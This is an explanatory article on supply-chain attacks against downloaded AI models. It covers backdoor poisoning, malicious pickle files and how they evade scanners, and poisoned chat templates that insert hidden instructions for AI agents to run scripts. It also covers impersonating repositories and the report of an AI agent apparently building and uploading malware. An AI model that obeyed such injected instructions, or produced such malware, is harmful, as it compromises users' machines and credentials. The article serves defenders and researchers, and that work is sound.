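# Supply-chain security of pretrained AI models: poisoning, tampering and the verification of downloaded weights

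## What is in a model download, and who could have altered it?

The supply chain of an AI model is all the people, organizations and computers that produce the model and pass it on, from the collection of its training text to the moment a user's machine loads it. Supply-chain security aims to prevent anyone in that chain from making the model harmful, and to detect it when someone does. It matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most organizations that run such a model did not train it but downloaded its files from a model hub, a site that hosts model repositories. Hugging Face is the largest. An attacker can reach these users through data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data, or through tampering, which means changing the model's files after its developer finished it.

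### The files in one download

In March 2025 an uploader called bartowski published the repository Qwen_QwQ-32B-GGUF, which holds compressed copies of QwQ-32B, a chat model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained. Qwen offered its own compressed version, but in the data published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, bartowski's had 126,981 downloads and Qwen's had 81,572. The case is ordinary, and nothing suggests that bartowski altered anything improperly.

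A person who downloads a chat model receives most or all of the following:

- The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, about 32 billion of them here. The machine turns the user's text into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to compute each piece of the answer. Weights account for nearly all of the download's size.
- The configuration gives the number of layers, their width and similar settings. The loading program needs it to build a network that the weights fit.
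- The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces called tokens and assigns each an integer, then turns the model's output back into text.
- The chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads, with markers where each speaker's turn begins. It runs every time the user sends a message, and it can insert text that the user never typed.
- Some repositories add Python code, usually because the model has a design that the standard libraries do not support. This code runs on the user's machine.

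Many repositories keep the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template as separate files. GGUF, the format that bartowski used, packs them into one file, which programs such as llama.cpp can run without any Python from the repository.

The compression, called quantization, stores weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. At 16 bits each, 32 billion weights take about 64 gigabytes; at 4 bits they take about 16, plus some overhead. The rounding changes most of the stored values, so even a copy that nobody has tampered with differs from the original and answers slightly differently. Hugging Face has no single field that marks a model as quantized. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, identified quantized ones by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

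### From training data to a running model

The developer produced those files in several steps. It first collected a very large body of text. In pretraining, its computers repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. The developer then fine-tuned the model, training it more briefly on selected examples to teach it to hold a conversation or refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again and publish the result as a whole new model or as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behavior when a user loads the two together.

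An attacker at any of these steps might make the model worse or add a backdoor, which is harder to notice. A backdoor is hidden behavior that the model shows only in response to a trigger, an input or circumstance the attacker chose.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts weaknesses by the stage at which they arise and treats packaging and supply chain as a single stage. The table adapts that scheme to a downloaded model and splits the packaging stage into smaller ones.

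| Stage | Who has write access | What an attacker there could change |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone whose web pages, code or documents the developer collects; maintainers of the datasets | Training examples, and through them what the model learns, including a response to a trigger |
| Pretraining | The developer's staff; operators of rented computers; suppliers of training software | The data mix, the training code, the saved checkpoints |
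| Fine-tuning | The developer; suppliers of example answers and ratings; later, anyone who downloads the weights | Refusals, opinions and habits of the model; a backdoor in the weights or in an adapter |
| Conversion | Whoever quantizes or reformats the model; authors of the conversion tool | Any weight, the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template |
| Upload | The owner of the publishing account; a thief who has its password or access token; the hub's operator | Every file in the repository, and the description that users read |
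| Download | Operators of the hub's servers, of mirrors and of a company's internal copies; anyone able to alter an unprotected connection | Whole files, by substitution |
| Loading | Authors of the loading software and of code packed with the model; anyone with access to the user's disk | The code that runs, the files on disk, the settings |

These positions give very different amounts of control. Someone who poisons a web page contributes a tiny part of the training data and cannot see the rest, but whatever the model learns from that page can pass to every later version. A dishonest converter controls every byte of the converted copy but reaches only the people who choose it. The table also includes the developer because the original publisher may be dishonest.

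### BadNets and the model supply chain

The supply-chain framing goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper considers a user who cannot afford to train a neural network and so either pays someone else to train it or downloads a trained one. The user tests the network on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy is at least some threshold *a\**. A malicious trainer therefore wants a network *F*<sub>adv</sub> that reaches *a\** on those images but gives a different answer from an honestly trained network on every input *x* that contains the trigger, written *P(x)* = 1. These two goals do not conflict as long as the test images do not contain the trigger, and the user has no way of knowing what trigger to include.

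Gu and colleagues built such a network for U.S. traffic signs by adding images of signs with stickers to the training set, with labels they chose. When the sticker was a yellow square, the network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the added images, a difference few users would find suspicious.

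They then tested whether a backdoor survives when an unsuspecting user adapts the model. They started with a network trained to misread any sign that carried the trigger, which classified only 1.3% of triggered U.S. images correctly, and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network did slightly better than one without the backdoor on clean images (74.9% against 72.7%) and worse on triggered ones (61.6% against 70.2%). When they first amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. Retraining therefore weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it. These were small image classifiers, and the retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, so the figures do not carry over to a language model fine-tuned in all its layers.

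Gu and colleagues end the paper by examining how people obtained models. The most popular source at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that linked to 39 models. An attacker could edit the wiki to link to a different file, break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. Twenty-two entries listed no hash, a short fingerprint of a file's bytes that lets a user detect changes. One model's hash did not match its file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, so this was probably not an attack, but it is fair evidence that a real substitution could have gone unreported.

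### How large the ecosystem has become

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, compared with those 39. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the first million took more than 1,000 days to accumulate from March 2022, and the second million took 335 days. Downloads are concentrated in a small number of models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. Download counts are a rough measure of use, since automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models.

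Much of what people publish on the hub is derived from other models. In the same March report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models, or over 200,000 when including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, followed by Google's models with 82,506. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). These figures differ at least partly because there is no agreed definition of a derivative. By any of these counts, a flaw in one family of base models could reach a very large number of other models.

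Most model conversions are made by people other than the original developer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54, or about one in 530. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds, was the third-largest source of derivatives. The October page showed 178,000 downloads for its conversion of a model named flint and 14,000 for the original. Many users therefore run files from someone other than the developer whose name they know.

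*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of derivation from their origin. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) drew family trees showing how 1.86 million models were related, but the trees depend on the hub's information about each model, much of which uploaders supply themselves. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong.

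In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced how models with known problems are reused. One sentiment classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, carried a public warning because its file format can run code when loaded. They found 24 models fine-tuned from it, some of which kept the unsafe format, and 594 references to it across 449 code repositories. Of 16,977 models with such warnings, 3,757 appeared in the code of at least one project. These warnings mark a danger and do not prove that anyone planted malicious code, but they had evidently not stopped developers from using the models.

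### Why weights are harder to check than software

Gu and colleagues recommended using trusted sources, protected downloads and digital signatures, as software security already does. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case for today's hubs and propose that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, which open-source software projects already use. These measures protect the delivery of a file, but judging its contents is a separate problem because weights differ from software in ways that matter here.

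A programmer can read source code that another programmer wrote, but a training procedure sets a model's weights, and a single weight has no meaning that a reviewer could look up. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present, but they did so by comparing clean images with triggered ones. A user who does not know the trigger cannot make that comparison.

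A user who doubts a download of open-source software can often build the program from its source and compare the result with the downloaded file. To do the same for a model, the user would need everything that went into training. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a developer would have to record: dataset versions and sampling rules, training scripts, software versions, settings and random seeds, the type of processor and its drivers. Few developers release all of this, although the research institute Ai2 (2026) is an exception and publishes its training data along with its weights. Even with a full record, the user would have to pay to repeat the training, and small differences in how parallel processors round sums can make the new weights slightly different from the originals.

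Chat models also lack a complete specification of what they should do. The right output of a sorting program can be stated exactly for every input, but testers can only try a chat model on a sample of prompts and judge its answers. An odd answer may therefore reflect a backdoor, an ordinary mistake or a matter of taste. It is also normal for a network to treat some inputs in a special way because, as Gu and colleagues point out, neural networks are meant to recognize properties of the input and respond to them.

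### Four separate questions

A person who asks whether a downloaded model is safe is asking several things at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- Are the files unchanged? This concerns bytes. A hash can settle it, provided that the user has the right hash to compare with.
- Who published them? This concerns the person or organization behind an account or a signing key.
- How was the model trained? This concerns the data, the base model and every round of training since.
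- Does the model behave as claimed? This concerns what it does on the inputs it will meet, including inputs that no tester thought of.

For the QwQ-32B copy, a matching hash shows that the user received the file bartowski uploaded. The user cannot use a hash to check whether that file is a faithful copy of Qwen's model, because quantization changed the weights and the hashes will differ. The account name identifies who did the conversion, provided nobody has stolen the account. Neither the hash nor the account name shows what data Qwen trained the model on, and Qwen has not released that data.

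A model can also have intact files and a verified publisher but still behave badly. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages and then signs the result, the signature is genuine and the files are intact, but the model has a backdoor. Tan and colleagues therefore hold that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. Conversely, an unsigned copy from a stranger may work exactly as described, but the user has little evidence that it does.

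## How can a model file run code on the machine that loads it?

Some model files contain instructions that the loading program runs as it reads them, so a downloaded model can harm its user before it produces an answer. These instructions have the same access to documents, passwords and the network as the user. Code can also come from the Python files that some repositories include, and a chat template can lead a model or its user to run a command. An attacker can use these routes without changing anything the model learned in training.

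### Pickle files are small programs

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, saves models with it. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object. Python carries them out with a simple interpreter that keeps its working values in a stack, adding and removing items at the top. To rebuild a block of weights, it goes roughly through these steps:

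1. An instruction gives the name of a Python function, in this case one that builds a block of numbers. The interpreter imports the function and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the shape of the block and the place where its numbers are stored.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
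4. Other instructions attach the result to the model under the name of the right layer.
5. A stop instruction ends the sequence, and Python returns whatever is on top of the stack as the finished model.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that at step 1 a file can name almost any Python function, not just those that build models. It can even name one that passes commands to the operating system. The attacker chooses the command, and the victim's machine runs it at step 3. The remaining instructions can rebuild a model that works normally, so the user may notice nothing. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that collected information about the machine, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's computer.

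### Formats without instructions, and restricted loading

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file consists of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would have to find a programming error in the loader to run code, which pickle does not require. Independent auditors have examined the format. GGUF, released in 2023, also stores weights as plain data, although the same file holds the chat template.

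The tradeoff is that safetensors is less flexible than pickle. Pickle can save nearly any Python object, including a model with an unusual design. To load such a model from a safetensors file, a user needs a library that already contains the code for that design.

PyTorch offers "weights only" loading for people who still have pickle files. This mode still follows pickle's instructions, but it checks every function name against an allowlist, a short list of functions that its developers consider safe, and stops at any other name. PyTorch introduced the mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a crafted file run code even with the mode switched on. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1, so users of those versions had to upgrade to be protected from it.

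The restriction also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file used a function outside PyTorch's list. Those 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Some library developers have responded by turning the restriction off in their own code. The flair library for text analysis does this, so its users get unrestricted loading without asking for it.

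### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues examined the model formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In March 2025, about 44.9% of the 16,661 such repositories contained a pickle model. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Most of these downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the download counts do not show which file a user loaded.

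In a later study, *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share. They examined 10,023 repositories that also had more than 1,000 monthly downloads but were created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Developers of new projects probably do choose safer formats more often, but the two figures don't establish a steep overall decline, because Qin and colleagues left out every older repository, and many of the most downloaded models are old. They also checked doubtful files individually, while Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions.

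Chat model developers now mostly publish weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose uploaders had added a pickle file containing the training settings.

Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows the result on the model's page. Qin and colleagues collected 10,125 files that might be pickle models, and 8,859 had a valid scan result. Of these, Hugging Face labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Of the 1,266 files without a valid result, 685 were pickle files, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible.

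Qin and colleagues then read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found every one harmless. Most were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, which use a general Python function called getattr to fetch part of an object. Attackers can use getattr too, so the scanner flags it. The 685 unscanned pickle files were also harmless. Qin and colleagues did not inspect the other files by hand, so they did not establish that the files labeled "safe" were safe. Of the scanned files, 34% carried a "caution" or "unsafe" label, and a user who sees that many warnings has little reason to take any one of them seriously.

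### Why scanners miss files

A scanner reads the pickle instructions without running them. The simplest kind flags any file that names a function on a blocklist of dangerous ones. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, works mainly this way, and it missed nine of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues gave it. Five used functions that were not on the list. Three used an ordinary function to load a second file containing the harmful part, and one placed its harmful instructions after an early stop instruction, at which ModelScan stopped reading. Python's libraries contain a very large number of functions, and a blocklist has to include every one that an attacker could misuse.

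Attackers can also exploit differences between how a scanner and Python read a file. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face and named the technique nullifAI. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the models opened a reverse shell. *Malicious ML Models on Hugging Face Exploit Broken Pickle Format* explains how they escaped PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses. Their makers compressed the files with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, and the pickle data inside was broken. PickleScan reported an error, but Python carries out instructions as it reads them, so code placed before the broken part could still run. PickleScan's developers have since fixed this.

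Qin and colleagues tested seven files that exploited similar differences in packaging, and none of three popular scanners could process any of them. They also built two files that never name the dangerous function directly. Each file changes the table Python uses to look up functions by number, then calls the function by its number. ModelScan scanned both files to the end and found nothing wrong.

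The table shows the two studies' measurements. A false alarm means that a tool flagged a harmless file or, for a restricted loader, refused to load it. The false-alarm and miss rates exclude files on which the tool gave no verdict.

| Tool | How it works | Tested by | No verdict | False alarms | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | Kellas and colleagues | None reported | 6.3% | 10.7% |
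| ModelScan | Blocklist | Qin and colleagues | 20.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Blocklist and allowlist | Qin and colleagues | 1.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Short allowlist | Qin and colleagues | 1.1% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | Kellas and colleagues | None reported | 0% | 47.6% |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader, one allowlist | Kellas and colleagues | None reported | 37.7% | 0% |
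| PickleBall | Restricted loader, an allowlist per library | Kellas and colleagues | None reported | 20.2% | 0% |
| DITTO | Traces the instructions; a language model judges them | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |

Kellas and colleagues tested 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files, while Qin and colleagues tested 959 harmless models and 92 malicious files. The tests are not independent, because Qin and colleagues took most of their malicious files from the earlier set. Earlier scanners had caught nearly all the malicious files in that set on Hugging Face. The tests would not include a file that had escaped every scanner, so the true miss rates could be higher than either study found.

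How often a scanner fails to reach a verdict matters as much as its error rates. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, which they grouped into 70 malicious, 65 harmless and 10 deliberately damaged families. Whenever ModelScan reached a verdict on a malicious or harmless family, it was right, which gives it a perfect score on the usual measures. But it reached a verdict on only 67 of these 135 families. It failed to process the other 68, of which 48 were malicious and 20 harmless. A company that let files through whenever the scan failed would have admitted all 48 malicious families, and one that blocked them would also have blocked the 20 harmless ones.

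Adding a second scanner did not solve the problem. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious families but also 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling caught the 48 that ModelScan had failed to process, but it also flagged every harmless family on which it gave a verdict. Lan and colleagues point out that these alarms are not entirely mistaken, because the harmless files contained constructions that a cautious user might want to know about. The files were all artificial, so these rates do not apply directly to Hugging Face, but scans do remain unfinished there. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes posing as a Qwen2 model. The file had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Each of the hub's scanners either showed "No issue" or still had the file in its queue.

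### Allowlists for each library, and judging functions in context

A harmless pickle file needs only the functions that rebuild one particular kind of model, and a user who knows which library produced the model can find those functions in the library's source code. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, automates this search. It starts with the definition of the model's class, looks up the type of every part the model can contain, then does the same for the parts of those parts until it finds no new types.

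PickleBall produces two lists, one of names that a file may import and one of functions it may call. For the 16 libraries tested, the import lists held 767 to 1,816 names, although actual files used at most 63. The call lists held only 61 to 64 functions and provided most of the protection. When a file imports a forbidden name, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if something uses it. Many models contain leftover training information that they don't need to produce answers, and the placeholders let these models load anyway.

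PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's single list. The gain came from four libraries whose models PyTorch's list rejected entirely. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, for instance, but only 15 of 51 models made with a recent version of YOLO, largely because those files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the libraries by hand before their analysis would work. They knew of no attack that combined permitted functions into something harmful, but they could not rule one out.

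DITTO also scans files, but it checks what a file does with each function. It opens the file with the model's own library, which avoids the packaging differences that defeat other scanners, and intercepts the pickle instructions before Python executes them. It then simulates the instructions, recording each sensitive step without performing it. It discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which assesses whether they look like a normal part of rebuilding the model. DITTO can therefore accept a YOLO file that uses getattr to fetch part of the model and reject a file that uses getattr to reach a system command.

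DITTO's detection rate depends on the language model it uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it detected all 92 malicious files. With the small GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24, mostly demonstrations that ran a trivial command. An attacker could also add text to the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues report only a preliminary test of this, in which the attack failed. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 67 false alarms across the 9,544 pickle files in their survey, and someone would have to examine each one, very possibly without finding any real attack.

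### Code that comes with the repository

Choosing safetensors does not help if the user then runs Python code from the same repository. Hugging Face's transformers library runs such code only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option to true. It then downloads the files and runs them as ordinary Python, without an allowlist and with all the user's permissions.

A user can read the code that comes with a model before running it, but the publisher can change that code later, and the user will run the new version unless they have pinned the download to a particular revision.

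The option also protects users only if the library enforces it correctly. In July 2026 the security company Zafran disclosed flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, that allowed a repository to bypass the trust_remote_code check even when users had left the option off. Other users run harmful code themselves. In May 2026 HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that impersonated another one and carried its malware in a loader script, not in the weights.

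### Chat templates

Publishers write chat templates in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops. A malicious template can run code directly if the loading software doesn't run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it away from the rest of the machine. Hugging Face checked more than 116,000 GGUF models for such templates in 2024 and found one dangerous template, a security researcher's demonstration, according to a description of the analysis reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

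A sandbox does not prevent a template from adding instructions to the conversation. Pillar Security (2025) described how an attacker could do this in a GGUF file. The template behaves normally until the user makes a certain kind of request, such as for a web page, and then inserts a hidden instruction, such as to include a link to the attacker's site. The attack doesn't change the weights, so comparing them with the originals would not reveal it. The attacker can also make the hub's page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Pillar Security informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, in June 2025. By its account, the platforms did not consider this a vulnerability in their own systems and left users to vet their models.

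That position is defensible because a hub cannot judge every instruction that a template might legitimately add. But few users read templates, although reading them is one of the easier checks available. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, a follow-up that covered 18 models and four programs for running them, notes that anyone who reads a template can spot an injected condition. It counted around 2,600 models with distinct templates among more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

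### The malspark scan

In November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious models on Hugging Face that used poisoned templates. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by November 27. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan by the malspark project of all 3,273,389 public model repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). The scan took place on November 26 and covered 572,184 chat templates (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

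Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which offered them as "uncensored" versions of chat models. Each file had a Windows program attached after the last block of weights, in a part that programs running GGUF files never read. In one file the program was compressed, which hid it from searches for the usual signs of a Windows program. The templates were clean at first, but on November 26, a few days after the upload, the account replaced them with templates that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into a terminal would extract and start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and give the attacker control of the machine.

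The other three models, from the account timdedid, had no program attached. Their template targeted AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run commands on the user's computer. When a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün could not recover everything the script would have fetched.

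According to ThreatRoundup, loading any of the five models did nothing by itself. The Mir2k attack needed a user to copy the command, and the timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run commands. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the hidden program but not the template that would help start it. Düzgün's figure counts downloads, although the title uses the word "victims", and nobody has reported how many machines the attackers reached.

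Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had raised no alarm about the files. By November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, and downloads had by then reached 2,807, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. A copy of one file remained on Ollama, another site that distributes models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed by hash that this copy was identical to the malicious file, and counted 173 downloads there. Moving to safetensors would have stopped only part of the attack. According to a Spectrum Security analysis cited by 黃, the format does not allow data after the weights, but models in it still depend on a template in a separate file, which an attacker can poison in the same way.

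Five models among 226,310 GGUF repositories is a very low rate, about one in 45,000, but Malspark's software looked only for suspicious templates and for data appended to model files. It did not run the models or test their answers, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would have passed if it had a clean template and no appended data.

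## How do false or altered models reach users through model hubs?

The easiest way for an attacker to get people to download a harmful model is to make it look like the work of a publisher they trust. The attacker can imitate the publisher, register an account name the publisher has given up, steal an access token for the publisher's account, or break into the hub or a service that converts models for the hub.

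### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter (openai/privacy-filter), an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. A few weeks later another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, reached Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News (2026) reported that its makers had copied OpenAI's description of the model. HiddenLayer, which identified the malware on May 7, noticed that the fake page's text differed in one way. It told users to download the whole repository and run a file from it, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

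The loader script began with decoy code that printed fake training progress. It then called a function named _verify_checksum_integrity, which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window without verifying anything. On Windows, this led, after two more downloads, to a program that collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to other computers. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message. The attackers kept the command on another site, so they could replace it at any time without changing the repository, and a scanner that read only the repository would not have seen the final program.

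The fake repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first and last name with three digits at the end. Some of these accounts also followed the user anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on April 24 with names like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All six contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address.

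### Download counts and likes as evidence

A download count records requests for files, which a program can make as easily as a person. Likes require accounts, but attackers can register accounts in bulk. Attackers also do this on GitHub, where users give projects stars. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign from late November 2026 whose accounts gave one another's repositories about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 each.

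False numbers also attract real users. A repository high on the trending list gets visitors who would never have searched for it, and their downloads add to the count. Long-standing popularity is somewhat better evidence, since more people have had time to notice and report problems, but it is still weak. The popular sentiment classifier, for example, has a public security warning. In the Privacy Filter case, a user could have learned more by following the link from OpenAI's website and comparing the account names.

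### Fake Qwen2 models and an AI agent's malware

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarizes an October report by Pluto Security on 31 malicious Hugging Face repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The most popular one, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If a user loaded it with trust_remote_code enabled, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

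That repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warns against counting downloads as infections, but it found signs of actual victims, which are better evidence of harm than the download count. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and nine machines, probably from one cluster, started mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

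The hub's scanners missed the threat because they searched for known malware and unsafe file formats, while the attacker had written ordinary Python. The malspark scan did not check for this kind of code either. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the first group of accounts, but the campaign continued with 19 more repositories within days.

In November the security company JFrog found malicious models that an AI agent had apparently made. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" on November 24. The repository contained three ways to run the attacker's code: Python files that needed trust_remote_code, two pickle files, and a chat template designed to escape its sandbox. The code collected passwords and keys from the server's settings and uploaded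 them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the upload looked like ordinary traffic to the hub.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had produced it and published that machine's secrets. From those secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the malware came from ARTEX running on the language model GPT-5.4. ARTEX is a security-testing tool that combines AI agents with software for finding weak points in networks. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes criminals using it in real attacks. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent.

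Five hours later the account, now under a different name, published "mistral-7b-utterance". It had no weights and no pickle file, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Current versions of PyTorch and transformers, with their default settings, would have protected a user from all three methods in the first model. The speed of the attack is more worrying, because if an agent can build, upload and test a fake model within hours, an attacker can lose many accounts and keep going.

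### Abandoned and renamed accounts

Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name, as in openai/privacy-filter. Developers write this pair into their programs, which then usually fetch the latest version. The pair points to whoever holds the account name at the time, though it looks like a permanent identity. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, found that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name again.

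If an account is deleted while it still holds a model, programs that request the model get an error. A stranger can then register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. The programs then run without the error, but they load the stranger's files.

A transfer is harder to notice because programs that use the old model names keep working, so their users have no reason to check. Suppose one company buys another and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so nobody has to change any code. If the company then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and upload models under the old names. The hub then serves the stranger's models instead of redirecting requests.

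Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps and marks those that Google has verified. Some of the verified models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and gained access to the isolated container where Vertex AI ran it, which had limited permissions. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the deployed model. They removed their code after each test.

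They also found thousands of open-source projects, including some well-known ones, that referred to names anyone could claim. Kaggle, another Google site that offers models from Hugging Face, had several vulnerable models too. A company can therefore be exposed without visiting Hugging Face. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared and blocking their deployment. In September the researchers wrote that the underlying risk remained. Their article describes demonstrations and reports no criminal use of the method.

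### Pinning a commit

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means specifying an exact version of a model as well as its name. Hugging Face repositories use Git, which records each change to a set of files as a commit and gives each commit a hash calculated from the files and their earlier history. After examining a model, a developer can put the hash of that version in the loading program's revision setting.

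If a stranger later takes over the account name, the new repository has a different history that does not contain the pinned commit, so the download fails and the developer finds out that something has changed. Pinning to a branch such as "main" does not give this protection, because the repository's owner can move a branch to a new commit at any time.

Pinning also protects against later changes by the publisher, such as the Mir2k account's switch to poisoned templates, but it doesn't help a user whose first download is already bad. With the fake Privacy Filter, even an unchanged loader script would have fetched the attackers' latest command from the other site.

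However, a pinned program does not receive corrections until somebody reviews a newer version and changes the hash. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano also suggest checking the model and then copying it to storage that the company controls. They advise developers to search their code for model names in less obvious places, such as default settings and comments.

### Stolen access tokens

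An access token is a string of characters that lets a program use a Hugging Face account without a password. Developers sometimes publish scripts with their tokens still inside. In December 2023 the company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 valid tokens in public code on GitHub and Hugging Face. Some of them allowed changes to the accounts that published Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three widely used families of language models.

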